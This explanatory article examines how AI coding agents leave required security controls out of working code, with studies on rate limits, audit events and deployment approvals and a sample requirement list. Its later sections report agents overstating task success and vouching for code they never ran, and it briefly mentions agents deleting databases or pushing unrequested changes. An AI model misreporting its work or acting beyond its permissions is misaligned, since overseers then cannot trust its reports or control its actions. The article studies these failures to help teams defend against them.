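# Accepting AI-written security and deployment code: missing controls and the systems that depend on them

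## What a silent omission is and why working code can hide it

A coding agent is a language model that plans work, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. If a developer asks it to "add password login to this service", the agent reads the existing files, writes new ones, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails and returns the result. Coding agents in 2026 also install packages, access the network and push branches to a shared repository, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Many developers let them do all this without confirming each step.

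Some of the code that agents write in this way consists of controls, which are mechanisms that prevent, limit or record harmful use, such as token checks, audit events and request limits. A silent omission is the absence of a required control from code that runs, passes its functional tests and raises no error. Functional tests check whether software does what users ask of it, not whether it refuses or records what it must. The person deciding whether to accept the code therefore sees a working program whose ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal that a control is missing.

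### An account service and what depends on it

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write an account service. The service registers users, checks their passwords and issues tokens, which are signed strings that a user's browser sends with each later request in place of the password. The company runs eight identical copies of the service and spreads the traffic across them. A separate payments service accepts the tokens, and anyone who presents a valid one can pay as that user. A fraud detector reads the account service's audit events and raises an alarm if, for example, a large transfer follows a password change within minutes. One pipeline, a set of scripts that runs whenever somebody merges new code, deploys all three systems.

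The payments service and the fraud detector are dependent systems. A dependent system is any service, job, report or person that relies on a control existing elsewhere to work correctly, so the auditor who signs off the company's access records is one too.

Credential-handling code stores passwords, keys and tokens and decides when tokens stop being valid. Audit logging records who did what and when, so that a detector or an investigator can reconstruct events later. Rate limiting caps how many requests a client can make in a given time. AppKernel's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a Python web framework, describes rate limiting as a way to stop password guessing, credential stuffing (trying passwords leaked from other sites) and systematic probing of an interface. CodeQL's *Missing rate limiting*, a rule for a code scanner, adds protection against floods of resource-intensive requests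 that bring a server down. Deployment automation builds, tests and releases the software. It holds the credentials that can change production and is where a company enforces rules such as "no release without a second person's approval".

### One endpoint and five ways to get it wrong

Here is a complete version of one small part of the account service, the code that runs when a user edits a profile:

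```python
def update_profile(request):
    user = verify_token(request)
    if user.id != request.body["user_id"]:
        return refuse(403)
    save_profile(request.body)
    audit("profile_changed", user.id)
```

The `if` statement and the refusal beneath it are the ownership check. They stop one user from editing another's profile.

An ordinary bug is a line of code that computes the wrong thing. If `save_profile` puts the phone number in the email column, the first user to reopen the page sees the mistake. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, similarly separates wrong expressions, such as off-by-one indexes and inverted conditions, from failures to reject invalid input.

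A profile-editing endpoint that lacks an ownership check has a silent omission. Every user can still edit their own profile, and the code is shorter and reads well. An AI assistant produced nearly this endpoint in one of the 14 coding sessions that *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes. It took the current user's identity from the request body, which the sender controls, so any user could edit any profile. The participant in that session saw the problem at once. Only one other participant caught a security issue that the task had not stated. The remaining twelve either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that was still vulnerable.

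An incomplete control is present and active, but it covers only some cases or an attacker can bypass it. For example, the ownership check might guard the web form while the mobile app's route calls `save_profile` directly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent tried to keep file requests inside a permitted folder by comparing paths as plain text. Such a comparison can accept `/uploads-private` because it begins with `/uploads`. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses separates absent access checks (CWE-862, copied in GCVE's *Missing Authorization*) from incomplete ones, which it classes as checks performed incorrectly (CWE-863, copied in GCVE's *Incorrect Authorization*).

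A disconnected control has code in the repository, but nothing calls that code on the path it should protect. For example, an agent writes a function `require_owner()` in `auth.py`, but no route uses it. In practice this is a silent omission, and it may be harder to spot than a missing function because a reviewer who searches for the function finds it. The security vendor DryRun Security had three agents build two applications. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that every codebase defined rate-limiting middleware (code meant to run before each request reaches its handler), but no agent connected it to the application. In the same test, the agents built a correct login check for ordinary web requests but did not attach it to the game's WebSocket, the channel that carries live play. That check could be classed as disconnected if one considers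 only the WebSocket, or as incomplete if one considers the whole service.

A newly introduced flaw is a harmful line that the agent added:

```python
SIGNING_KEY = os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "dev-secret")
```

If the company forgets to set the key, the service signs its tokens with a fallback string from the code, so anyone who has seen the code can forge a token for any user. DryRun found such fallback secrets in all three agents' versions of the game. Unlike the missing ownership check, this flaw is in a line of code that a reviewer or scanner can find.

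Bai and colleagues sort such failures into Omission, Inadequacy and Introduction, which correspond roughly to silent omission, incomplete control and newly introduced flaw. The first pair matches only loosely, because in 42 of their 82 Omission cases the agent left a dangerous call in the code it was supposed to repair, so the code did contain a wrong line. They studied repair tasks using GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those of 2026, so the categories probably apply to current agents better than the proportions do.

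### Why an absence has no symptom

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study by the compliance-software company Vanta, tested three Claude models. One task asked for a tool that uploads files to a bucket, a container in Amazon's S3 storage. Two calls, `create_bucket` and `upload_file`, complete the task. Hardening the bucket takes four more calls, but the request doesn't require them and leaving them out raises no error. A bucket without default encryption accepts and returns files just as an encrypted one does, so the omission shows only when somebody inspects the settings.

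The encryption part of this example is out of date. The Vanta paper notes that Amazon has encrypted all new buckets by default since January 2023 and has blocked public access to them since April of that year, so a tool that omits those calls still gets a bucket with both protections. The bucket still lacks access logs, versioning and a rule against unencrypted connections. Reviewers therefore have to check the running system as well as the source file to tell whether a control is missing.

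Whether a missing control counts as an omission also depends on whether someone has required it. SOC 2, the auditing standard behind the Vanta test, sets objectives but leaves the technical means to each company and its auditor, so two careful readers could score the same file differently. Without a stated requirement, a reviewer cannot tell whether a missing login limit is an omission or a reasonable choice for an internal tool.

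Honest users can log in equally well with or without a rate limit. *Rate limiting*, in the documentation for another web framework, Psychic, gives an example login rule of five attempts per 15 minutes per IP address. A service with that rule behaves identically to one without it until the sixth attempt, so someone who mistypes a password twice never encounters it. Even a service with a limiter may allow too many attempts. The documentation warns that counters inside one process do not coordinate across copies. If each of the eight copies of the account service counts alone, a password guesser whose requests are spread evenly among them gets forty attempts instead of the intended five.

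Missing audit events are even harder to notice. The user sees the new address in their profile, and the gap matters only when an investigator asks who changed it. Meanwhile, the fraud detector receives no events and raises no alarm, just as it would if there were no fraud.

A control that exists can still stop working during a fault. Suppose the eight copies keep a shared count of login attempts in one database, and that database goes down. The limiter cannot run, so the service either fails open, letting every attempt through, or fails closed, refusing them all. MITRE's *CWE-636* classes failing open as a weakness and attributes it to the wish to "fail functional", keeping the product running and support costs down. It lists a false sense of security among administrators as the least of the consequences. But failing closed here would stop every honest user from logging in, and a company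 may reasonably choose differently for a login limit than for a token check. In either case, the code that handles the failure runs only during a fault, so a release can look healthy for months before anyone learns what that code does.

### Why the tests pass

Developers usually base a functional test on what the feature is meant to do. For `update_profile`, the test logs in as a user, changes that user's address and confirms the change. It passes whether or not the code checks that the user owns the profile. To catch a missing ownership check, a second test has to log in as one user, try to change another user's profile and confirm that the attempt is refused. A developer would write that test only if they already had the check in mind.

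In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write 28 web backends for BaxBench, a benchmark that runs functional tests and real attacks against generated applications. Working from the benchmark's plain task descriptions, the model put neither rate limiting nor a login lockout in any of the 28 files, and no test in the benchmark scores either control. Some programs lost marks for being stricter. One would not start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplies, and another required passwords of at least eight characters while the test used `pass1`. Farinha built the security manual that the study evaluates. The counts come from a text search, which cannot establish that a control works but is better evidence that one is absent.

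In a smaller case from the same study, the language model used as a judge passed two versions of a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. One version had an upper bound on n and immediately rejected an input of 10<sup>15</sup>. The other had no bound and ran until the test system killed it after 60 seconds.

Coverage figures do little to expose a missing check because they measure only how much of the existing code the tests run. A suite can run every line of the shortened `update_profile` without revealing that the check is missing. *Code Sophistication* (2022) cites earlier work in which "faults of omission", specifically missing conditional paths, were the largest category of faults that coverage criteria left undetected. Human programmers make these faults too. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding the line behind a failure, reports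 that about 30% of the real faults in the Defects4J collection involve omitted code and that such faults are generally hard to locate.

If the agent that left out the ownership check also writes the tests, it is likely to leave out the test that non-owners are refused access. OWASP's guide says that such a suite provides no independent assurance. An engineer can examine the suite with a removal test, which involves disabling the control and seeing whether any test fails. This is a targeted form of mutation testing, in which small changes are made to code to find out whether the tests detect them. If no test fails, the suite would not have caught the omission. If there is no control to disable, the engineer has found the omission.

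The work report, the agent's own account of what it changed, ran and verified, can also fail to reveal an omission. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that this report often becomes the main record of a task, both for the developer and for later agents that resume the work. In one of their cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The agent had made the edit, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out only when the same errors came back. A missing ownership check would have produced no such errors, and a report that lists completed work can be entirely true without mentioning that the check is missing.

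### Code an agent wrote and actions an agent takes

News coverage of coding agents tends to mix two risks. The first is a flaw in the code an agent writes. For example, an agent writes an account service without an ownership check, the company releases it, and the gap stays in production long after the agent's session has ended. The second is damage the agent does while it runs. An agent with a developer's full permissions might delete a database or push a change that nobody asked for. The two risks need different remedies, because a sandbox and short-lived credentials restrict what the agent can do but don't supply a check it never wrote, and a careful code review can't undo a command the agent has already run.

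Silent omission belongs to the first risk, but the two risks overlap in deployment automation. An agent writes pipeline definitions and build scripts as it writes any other code, but OWASP notes that these files execute automatically in trusted contexts with elevated privileges. If the agent leaves the approval step out of the example company's pipeline, every later merge goes to production without anyone's consent, including merges that an agent prepared. The account service, the payments service and the fraud detector all lose that protection, even if their own code is flawless.

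A common-cause omission is the same control missing in several places for one reason, such as a shared model, prompt or template. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when different agent frameworks produced similar insecure solutions. All seven frameworks in their study ran on the same model and received the same tasks, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks.

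## How often agents leave controls out, and what asking for them changes

Someone has to decide which controls should exist before anyone can say that one is missing. The best time to list them is before the agent starts. A reviewer who first sees the account service as finished code will tend to check the controls it has, and may never think of the missing login limit. The list also affects what the agent writes. In several experiments from 2026, agents left out controls when given a plain request, but included them when the request named them or a standard that implies them.

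### What is missing when nobody asks

The most direct measurement comes from *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* In July 2026, researchers at Vanta gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 four tasks: the S3 upload tool, an authentication service, a database module in Terraform (a language for declaring cloud infrastructure), and a handler for uploaded files that contain personal data. Each model did each task twice, once from a request that didn't mention security and once from the same request plus a sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the result was subject to SOC 2. The researchers scored all 24 programs against rubrics they had written beforehand, with 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task. The table gives the share of items met without the added sentence, then with it.

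| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database module | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Upload handler | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| S3 tool | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

Without the sentence, the programs met between 47% and 88% of the items. The 47%, from the older models, understates how protected their programs were, because counting Amazon's default protections raises it to 60%.

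*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a broader but cruder study for the security consultancy IOActive, covers rate limiting and deployment. It gave 27 models and coding applications the same 730 prompts, none of which used security terms, and used 72 automated detectors to score the 19,710 results as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. Rate limiting was missing from 98.8% of the 81 samples checked for it, the worst result of any category. Container configurations failed in 70.2% of 810 samples, and build-and-release pipelines failed in 63.9% of 675. The pipeline failures include both omissions, such as missing approval gates, and added flaws, such as passwords in the pipeline file.

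These figures are rough. The 81 rate-limiting samples come from only three prompts, each answered by all 27 systems. Flood gives the average security score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places, and calls authentication 50% vulnerable on one page and 96.3% on another. Every verdict comes from static detectors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's ranking above Claude Opus 4.6 may reflect those detectors more than the models. The paper has no limitations section, and IOActive sells the kind of expert review it recommends.

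Two other studies support the rate-limiting result. Farinha's found 28 backends without a limiter. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), missing rate limits are among CodeQL's most frequent findings in generated JavaScript for registering accounts, handling tokens and submitting payments. Three different methods therefore lead to the same conclusion, that models rarely add a limiter unasked.

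A service may be rate-limited in production even if its source code has no limiter, because a company can enforce limits at a gateway in front of its services. Vanta's researchers make the same point about cloud settings, where a company can have its platform reject unencrypted storage regardless of who wrote the configuration. But no platform rule can detect that a download handler lacks an ownership check, so controls inside the application depend more heavily on the code.

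### Why password hashing arrives unasked

Vanta's researchers had expected models to do well on application code and badly on infrastructure. Before running the database module, they predicted scores of 40 to 60%, but the two models then in the study both scored 77%. They now think models include a control when it is part of how such code is normally written. Login examples almost always hash the password, so the models hash it too. Terraform's database resource has named settings for encryption, backup retention and deletion protection, and the models included all three without being asked, but they omitted the S3 tool's separate hardening calls.

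This suggests that an agent building the account service will probably hash passwords and verify tokens, but may leave out a login limit and an audit event because a login endpoint works without them. The rule isn't reliable, though, since Fable 5 added audit logging to its authentication service without being asked. The researchers also arrived at the explanation after seeing only four tasks, and they call it an untested hypothesis.

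If it is right, a company can make controls the default. Vanta's researchers suggest a wrapper that makes new buckets encrypted, private and logged by default. The account service could have a similar helper that adds a token check and a limiter to every new route unless the developer turns them off. Nobody in the study tried this.

The surrounding code probably also affects how often models leave controls out. All 24 programs started in an empty folder, which might lead a model to write demonstration code. In a repository of hardened code, the model could copy the hardening and score better, but it could equally copy an omission from the existing code.

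### What asking changes

The SOC 2 sentence raised the two older models' scores by an average of 46 points on the upload handler, 43 on the S3 tool and 23 on the database module. The paper's summary gives a gain of 23 to 50 points, but that range excludes the authentication service. On that task, which is the closest to the running example, the average gain was 4 points, and Fable 5 gained nothing.

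Even with the sentence, the authentication service still lacked some controls. No version had a hook for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or a way to close the account of someone who had left. The original two models' versions also failed an item on secure cookie settings, but that item arguably didn't apply because they used tokens and set no cookies. Vanta's researchers conclude that a team has to name such controls one by one. They also recommend naming exact dependency versions, which six of the eight application programs in the original set did not specify.

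Farinha divides these cases into capability failures, where the model cannot implement the control, and specification failures, where it could, but nobody said the control was required and the model did not guess that it was. Both look the same in the finished code. To tell them apart, someone has to state the requirement and run the same model again.

Farinha did this with the 28 BaxBench backends. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each one from three prompts: the benchmark's plain task, that task with a curated warning about the weaknesses the benchmark attacks, and that task with requirements from Farinha's own security manual. A separate agent chose the requirements by querying the manual through a tool server, without seeing the tests. The table shows how many files contained two of the controls.

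| Control | Plain task | Curated warning | Requirements delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate or resource limiting | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Login lockout | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

The model was the same each time, so in those 16 cases it evidently could write some kind of limit but had not been told to. However, the counts show only whether a control was present, not whether it was correct, and "rate or resource limiting" may include a cap on request size, which does nothing to stop password guessing.

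With the curated warning, 85% of the working programs resisted every attack, compared with 65% for the plain task and 86% with requirements delivered. But no program written from the warning included a rate limiter, because the warning covered only what the benchmark tests, which leaves out rate limits. Farinha's own list had a similar gap. In one scenario, an attacker could exhaust the server with a malicious search pattern. None of the 41 requirements supplied for that task dealt with such patterns, and the program failed to resist the attack. The curated warning mentioned the problem, and the program written from it resisted the attack.

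Stricter code also failed more functional tests. In a second experiment, Farinha gave Claude Code with Opus 4.7 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the test results. When the agent received the requirements, the share of tasks passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share passing every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share passing both rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, a difference that could be chance. On BaxBench, the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 17 to 18 of 28.

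Many of the functional tests that stopped passing had sent input that the stricter code rejects. Besides supplying a short secret and a short password, the BaxBench tests sent one request with an undeclared field and another with no content type, and the new programs refused both requests. Two other programs were broken, one because its validator rejected every valid expression and the other because it used a library that was not installed. So when a functional test starts failing after a team adds security requirements, someone has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

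General requests for security have less predictable effects. Flood tested six levels of guidance on nine models. Adding "write secure code" lowered seven models' scores and raised the two Claude models' scores by about four and six points. Five of the nine did best with examples of secure and insecure code, but three older open models did best with no security guidance. A team should therefore test its wording on the model it uses.

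*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) found that a more specific paragraph of security requirements helped both agents tested, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent built 100 web applications twice, once with the paragraph and once without. The paragraph cut scanner findings by about a third, mostly by fixing missing security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

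The security paragraph also roughly doubled the average number of packages each application declared, from about three to more than six. Some of the additions had no purpose. Among 38 pairs of applications whose specifications involved no users or accounts, 36 had a login or session package in the version with the security paragraph, compared with 17 in the plain version. High-severity warnings about dependencies rose from 198 to 344, roughly in line with the number of packages. Andročec concludes that a team should fit its requirements to the application and name the libraries it wants.

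### What the counts can miss

Whether a search finds flaws depends on which kinds it checks for. Vanta's researchers first searched their original 16 programs for four dangerous practices: public storage permissions, weakly protected passwords, credentials in the code and personal data in logs. They found none. Suspecting that the list was too narrow, they added five more kinds of flaw and searched the same files again. This time they found three real vulnerabilities, all in upload handlers written without the SOC 2 sentence. One exposed a debugging console through which an attacker could run commands on the server. The other two let anyone download stored files without logging in, and one of them also had a page listing every user's name and email address. The versions written with the sentence had none of these three vulnerabilities.

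The researchers made the second list after reading the code, so it can't be used to calculate a fair rate of vulnerabilities. It does show that "no problems found" means only that none of the problems on the list were found.

Automated scoring also introduced errors. The researchers built a scorer that looked for text patterns, much as a simple compliance scanner might. They compared it with a language model that graded the same programs with the source model and prompt hidden. The two scores differed on 27 of 216 judgments, and the pattern scorer's was lower in 21 of those. It often misjudged careful code. For example, it gave no credit for a 30-day backup period if the program stored the number in a variable. It also classified a rule that rejected open network access as allowing it, because the rule contained the address range being rejected.

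The scorer also passed code it should have failed. Opus 5's database module skips the final backup when someone deletes a database outside production. The module sets this option with a condition, so the scorer's pattern for the dangerous value never matched. For the original programs, the researchers checked every failure by hand but only some of the passes, so more errors of this kind may remain.

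Code can also meet a rubric item without removing the underlying risk. All six database modules kept the master password out of the source file, but two generated a random password that Terraform then saved unencrypted in its state file. Opus 5 described this exposure in a comment but still generated the password this way.

Vanta's researchers, Farinha and Andročec each generated only one program per combination of task, model and prompt. Flood reran prompts on 20 models five times each, at a setting that makes outputs vary more. In 13.8% of the individual tests, the result changed between fully secure and fully vulnerable across runs. A difference of one rubric item between two models therefore means little. Gains of three to seven items, as on most of the SOC 2 tasks, are harder to attribute to chance, although their exact size is uncertain. For the same reason, a control may disappear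 when an agent regenerates a file.

Vanta and Farinha both had an interest in their results, which is another reason for some caution. Vanta sells compliance software, and its study promotes an instruction file that the company distributes. Farinha was testing his own manual and tool server. Both published their outputs for others to check. The Vanta study covers only Claude models and only source code that nobody ran.

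### Whether people leave out the same controls

None of the experiments above had people do the same tasks, so they cannot show that agents omit more controls than programmers do. Security benchmarks for generated code typically lack a matching set of human-written programs, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026).

The closest evidence on missing controls comes from *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 159 developers, recruited through a freelancing site, to build a small web application with registration, login and a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and reviewed the 138 submissions that worked.

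| Problem in working submissions | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective protection against forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| Inadequate input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The first row concerns cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. The usual defence is to include in the real page a secret value that the malicious page cannot read. An application works without this defence, and nearly everyone, with or without AI, left it out or got it wrong. People working alone were about twice as likely to store passwords insecurely. Overall security scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. The participants used a chat assistant, so the results may not carry over to an agent that writes the whole application.

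Human developers also seem to need explicit requests for security. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) concluded that someone has to ask for it even in password storage, where the need ought to be obvious. Easier programming interfaces were not enough if developers had to switch the protection on. This resembles the SOC 2 study, where the code omitted optional calls but not built-in settings.

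Other comparisons favour human code but mostly measure flaws introduced into the code rather than controls left out. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), people using an early assistant wrote more vulnerabilities than people without one and more often believed that their insecure answers were secure. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI code. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced scanner-detected vulnerabilities about 3.8 times as often as commits written by people alone. Developers chose when to rely on the agent, so the two sets of commits may differ in other ways.

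Researchers have begun to compare AI-written infrastructure code with human-written code, in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) and *Compared to What?* (2026). *Compared to What?* explains that without a human reference, a high count of scanner findings could mean that models write insecure code, that they write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags any template. IOActive's figures for containers and pipelines could have any of these explanations.

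For audit logging, the closest study is *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026), which compares general logging in agents' and people's changes across 77 repositories. But a program can log many errors without recording who changed a password. No study appears to count missing audit events or rate limits in code that people and agents wrote for the same task. A company that wants to know whether its agents leave out more controls than its staff could score some of its older, human-written services against the same requirement list.

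### A one-page requirement list for the account service

Two published documents can serve as source material. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), now at version 5.0, lists requirements for applications in three levels. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, covers how software is developed. According to Farinha's summary of the SSDF, organisations should define their security requirements and design the software to meet them.

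The company first chooses an ASVS level. Farinha's manual, which has three similar levels, bases the choice on how exposed the application is, how sensitive its data is and how much harm a failure would do. The account service faces the internet and its tokens authorise payments, so the lowest level would be hard to justify. An engineer then removes requirements for features the service lacks, such as file uploads, and asks the owners of the payments service and the fraud detector what they assume about the account service.

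Each remaining item then becomes a behaviour that someone could observe. A general requirement to resist password guessing needs a number, and the company might choose five attempts in 15 minutes. Because the service runs as eight copies, the line also has to say that they share one count. Finally it has to say what happens when that count is unavailable. The result could look like this:

| No. | Required behaviour | Who relies on it |
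|---|---|---|
| C1 | The service stores passwords only as Argon2 hashes, using the company's approved library. | Users |
| C2 | The service refuses to start without a signing key. | Payments service |
| C3 | Logging out, changing a password or closing an account ends all of that user's tokens. | Payments service |
| C4 | Users can read and change only their own profiles, through every route. | Users |
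| C5 | Login supports a second factor, and administrators can close accounts. | Payments service, auditor |
| A1 | Every login, failed login, password change, profile change and account closure creates an audit event with the user, time and source address. | Fraud detector, auditor |
| A2 | A password change fails if the service cannot store its audit event. | Fraud detector |
| R1 | An account accepts five login attempts in 15 minutes, counted across all eight copies. | Users, payments service |
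| R2 | If the shared count is unavailable, each copy counts alone and alerts the on-call engineer. | Users |
| D1 | Nothing reaches production until a second person approves it, and no agent can give that approval. | All three systems |
| D2 | Only the release step can read production credentials. | All three systems |
| – | Out of scope: file uploads and login through other companies' accounts. | |

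This company chose the numbers and options in A2 and R2 itself rather than quoting them from either standard. In R2, for instance, it accepted that a guesser might get forty attempts during an outage so that honest users can still log in. C5 names controls that the SOC 2 sentence did not produce. C1 specifies a library because of Andročec's results. Twelve of his Node.js applications used only packages that need no compiling at installation, and they had no high-severity dependency warnings. The 67 that used at least one of the alternatives averaged 5.1 each. He made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is more a lead than a finding. The last row is meant to discourage unwanted features.

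Andročec's security paragraph would be a reasonable starting point for the wording, but it omits rate limits and audit events. The SSDF mostly affects how the company handles the list of requirements. A named person approves the list before the agent starts, and the company keeps it in the repository so that later changes are visible.

One practical reason to keep the requirements to one page is that an agent may not read all of a longer text. Farinha's server returned between 45,000 and 76,000 characters of requirements per query, and in 41 of the 59 DualGauge sessions, Claude Code saved the answer to a file and read only part of it. Vanta's researchers warn that an instruction also loses influence as a session grows and can disappear when the agent compresses its history, so they recommend a file that the agent rereads at the start of each session. They had not yet tested whether their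 own file works.

The numbers in the first column let the agent mark where it has dealt with each requirement. In Farinha's BaxBench run, 27 of the 28 programs written with requirements cited them by identifier. He checked 202 citations that each pointed to a single control, and in 192 cases the file contained that control. His search could not find the control for the other ten. The citations can help a reviewer find the relevant code, but a citation alone is not enough to mark a requirement as met.

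The list will probably have less influence on an agent that is editing an existing system. Andročec cites a benchmark of 186 feature requests in real projects, where only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure and hints about vulnerabilities did not help. His own applications were built from scratch, so the agent was still choosing the defaults. A reviewer can still use the list to check each change to an existing system, including changes made by people.

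## Checking an agent's report of its work

When the agent finishes the account service, it returns a work report with the code. Suppose the report ends with "rate limiting and audit logging are in place". That sentence relates to four rows of the requirement list (A1, A2, R1 and R2), and a reviewer who believes it may tick off all four without opening a file.

Many developers now give an agent a task and read its report at the end instead of watching each step. Yang and colleagues point out that when people barely review the code, the report may be the main basis for accepting it. If the report lists rate limiting as done, an agent that resumes the work later also has little reason to check it.

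### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the session's records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. The lack of a test alone does not make a claim unfaithful. The researchers drew two sets of reports from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions.

For one set, the researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. The other set consists of claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The researchers sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, with some in more than one.

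| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the page still worked the old way. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause. |
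| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to an older commit. |

When agents overstated their success, they had often made real edits and passed tests. The three subtypes of overstated success resemble the ways a control can be missing. In 110 claims, the agent reported work as complete when a required part was unfinished, as would happen if a limiter covered the web login but not the mobile one. In 71, the code failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. One agent raised a default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still explicitly requested 100 results. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. This mistake is easy to make with a disconnected control, because the agent did write the function.

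The random sample gives an idea of how often reports contain unfaithful claims. The admitted cases show what kinds of claims users dispute and what happens afterwards, but not how often such claims occur, because a claim entered the set only if a user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. So 69.3% is a share of admitted claims, and multiplying it by 37.24% would not give the share of reports that overstate success. The admitted cases probably also under-represent missing controls, since users rarely notice them.

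Yang and colleagues describe the 37.24% figure as a finding about the sampled reports, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They could not determine whether some claims were true, so the actual share may be higher. The sessions come from early adopters who publish their logs, and company codebases may differ.

Correcting an admitted problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few much longer cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude periods when the user was reading or thinking. They also cover only problems that somebody caught, so they are a poor guide to the consequences of a false claim that nobody challenges.

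*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, including sessions from SWE-chat, using GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected the agent's work. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. In more than a quarter of those, it had also broken an explicit constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. A reviewer should therefore expect some agents to mark R1 as done when it isn't.

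The 22.58% is a share of episodes with visible objections, not of sessions. It does not independently confirm the results of Yang and colleagues, because they took their admitted cases from these annotations. Misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as episodes of all kinds became rarer. But Tang and colleagues found no significant growth within either code editors or command-line tools. Some of the overall increase may therefore come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes.

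*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test, using a benchmark of 25 tasks in which coding agents build, extend or tune other agents. In the building and tuning tasks, 61 runs by five models ended with a final report. The researchers compared each report with the run's records and found contradictions in nine reports: six of the 42 from building and three of the 19 from tuning. Their criterion was stricter than Yang and colleagues' because they did not count claims that merely lacked support.

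All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion. The researchers found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few reports, the true rate could still plausibly be one in ten. In four of the six contradicted building reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

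For the extending tasks, Wang and colleagues checked the delivered agents instead. In 13 of 33 deliveries, the new agent reported results at run time that conflicted with its own logs or stored data. Ordinary software can have the same fault. An audit routine could print "event stored" whether or not the database accepted the event, so a reviewer should not accept that message as evidence that the event was stored.

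### False claims and honest misreadings

An agent can also report accurately on the wrong task. Suppose it takes "rate limiting" to mean a cap on the size of each request. It builds the cap, tests it and reports that rate limiting is in place. The session's records support the report as the agent meant it, but the code doesn't limit how often an attacker can guess passwords.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found signs that agents consistently repeat such misreadings. He ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from Python projects. When a model submits a patch in all five runs and none passes the project's tests, he calls this a silent semantic failure.

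| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Silent semantic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 bugs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Failed patches for the same bug tended to be similar. One bug required removing an automatic data conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept the conversion and tried to add a warning about it. Getting the same answer from a second run of the same model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude could also have truthfully reported "added a deprecation warning" without having fixed the bug.

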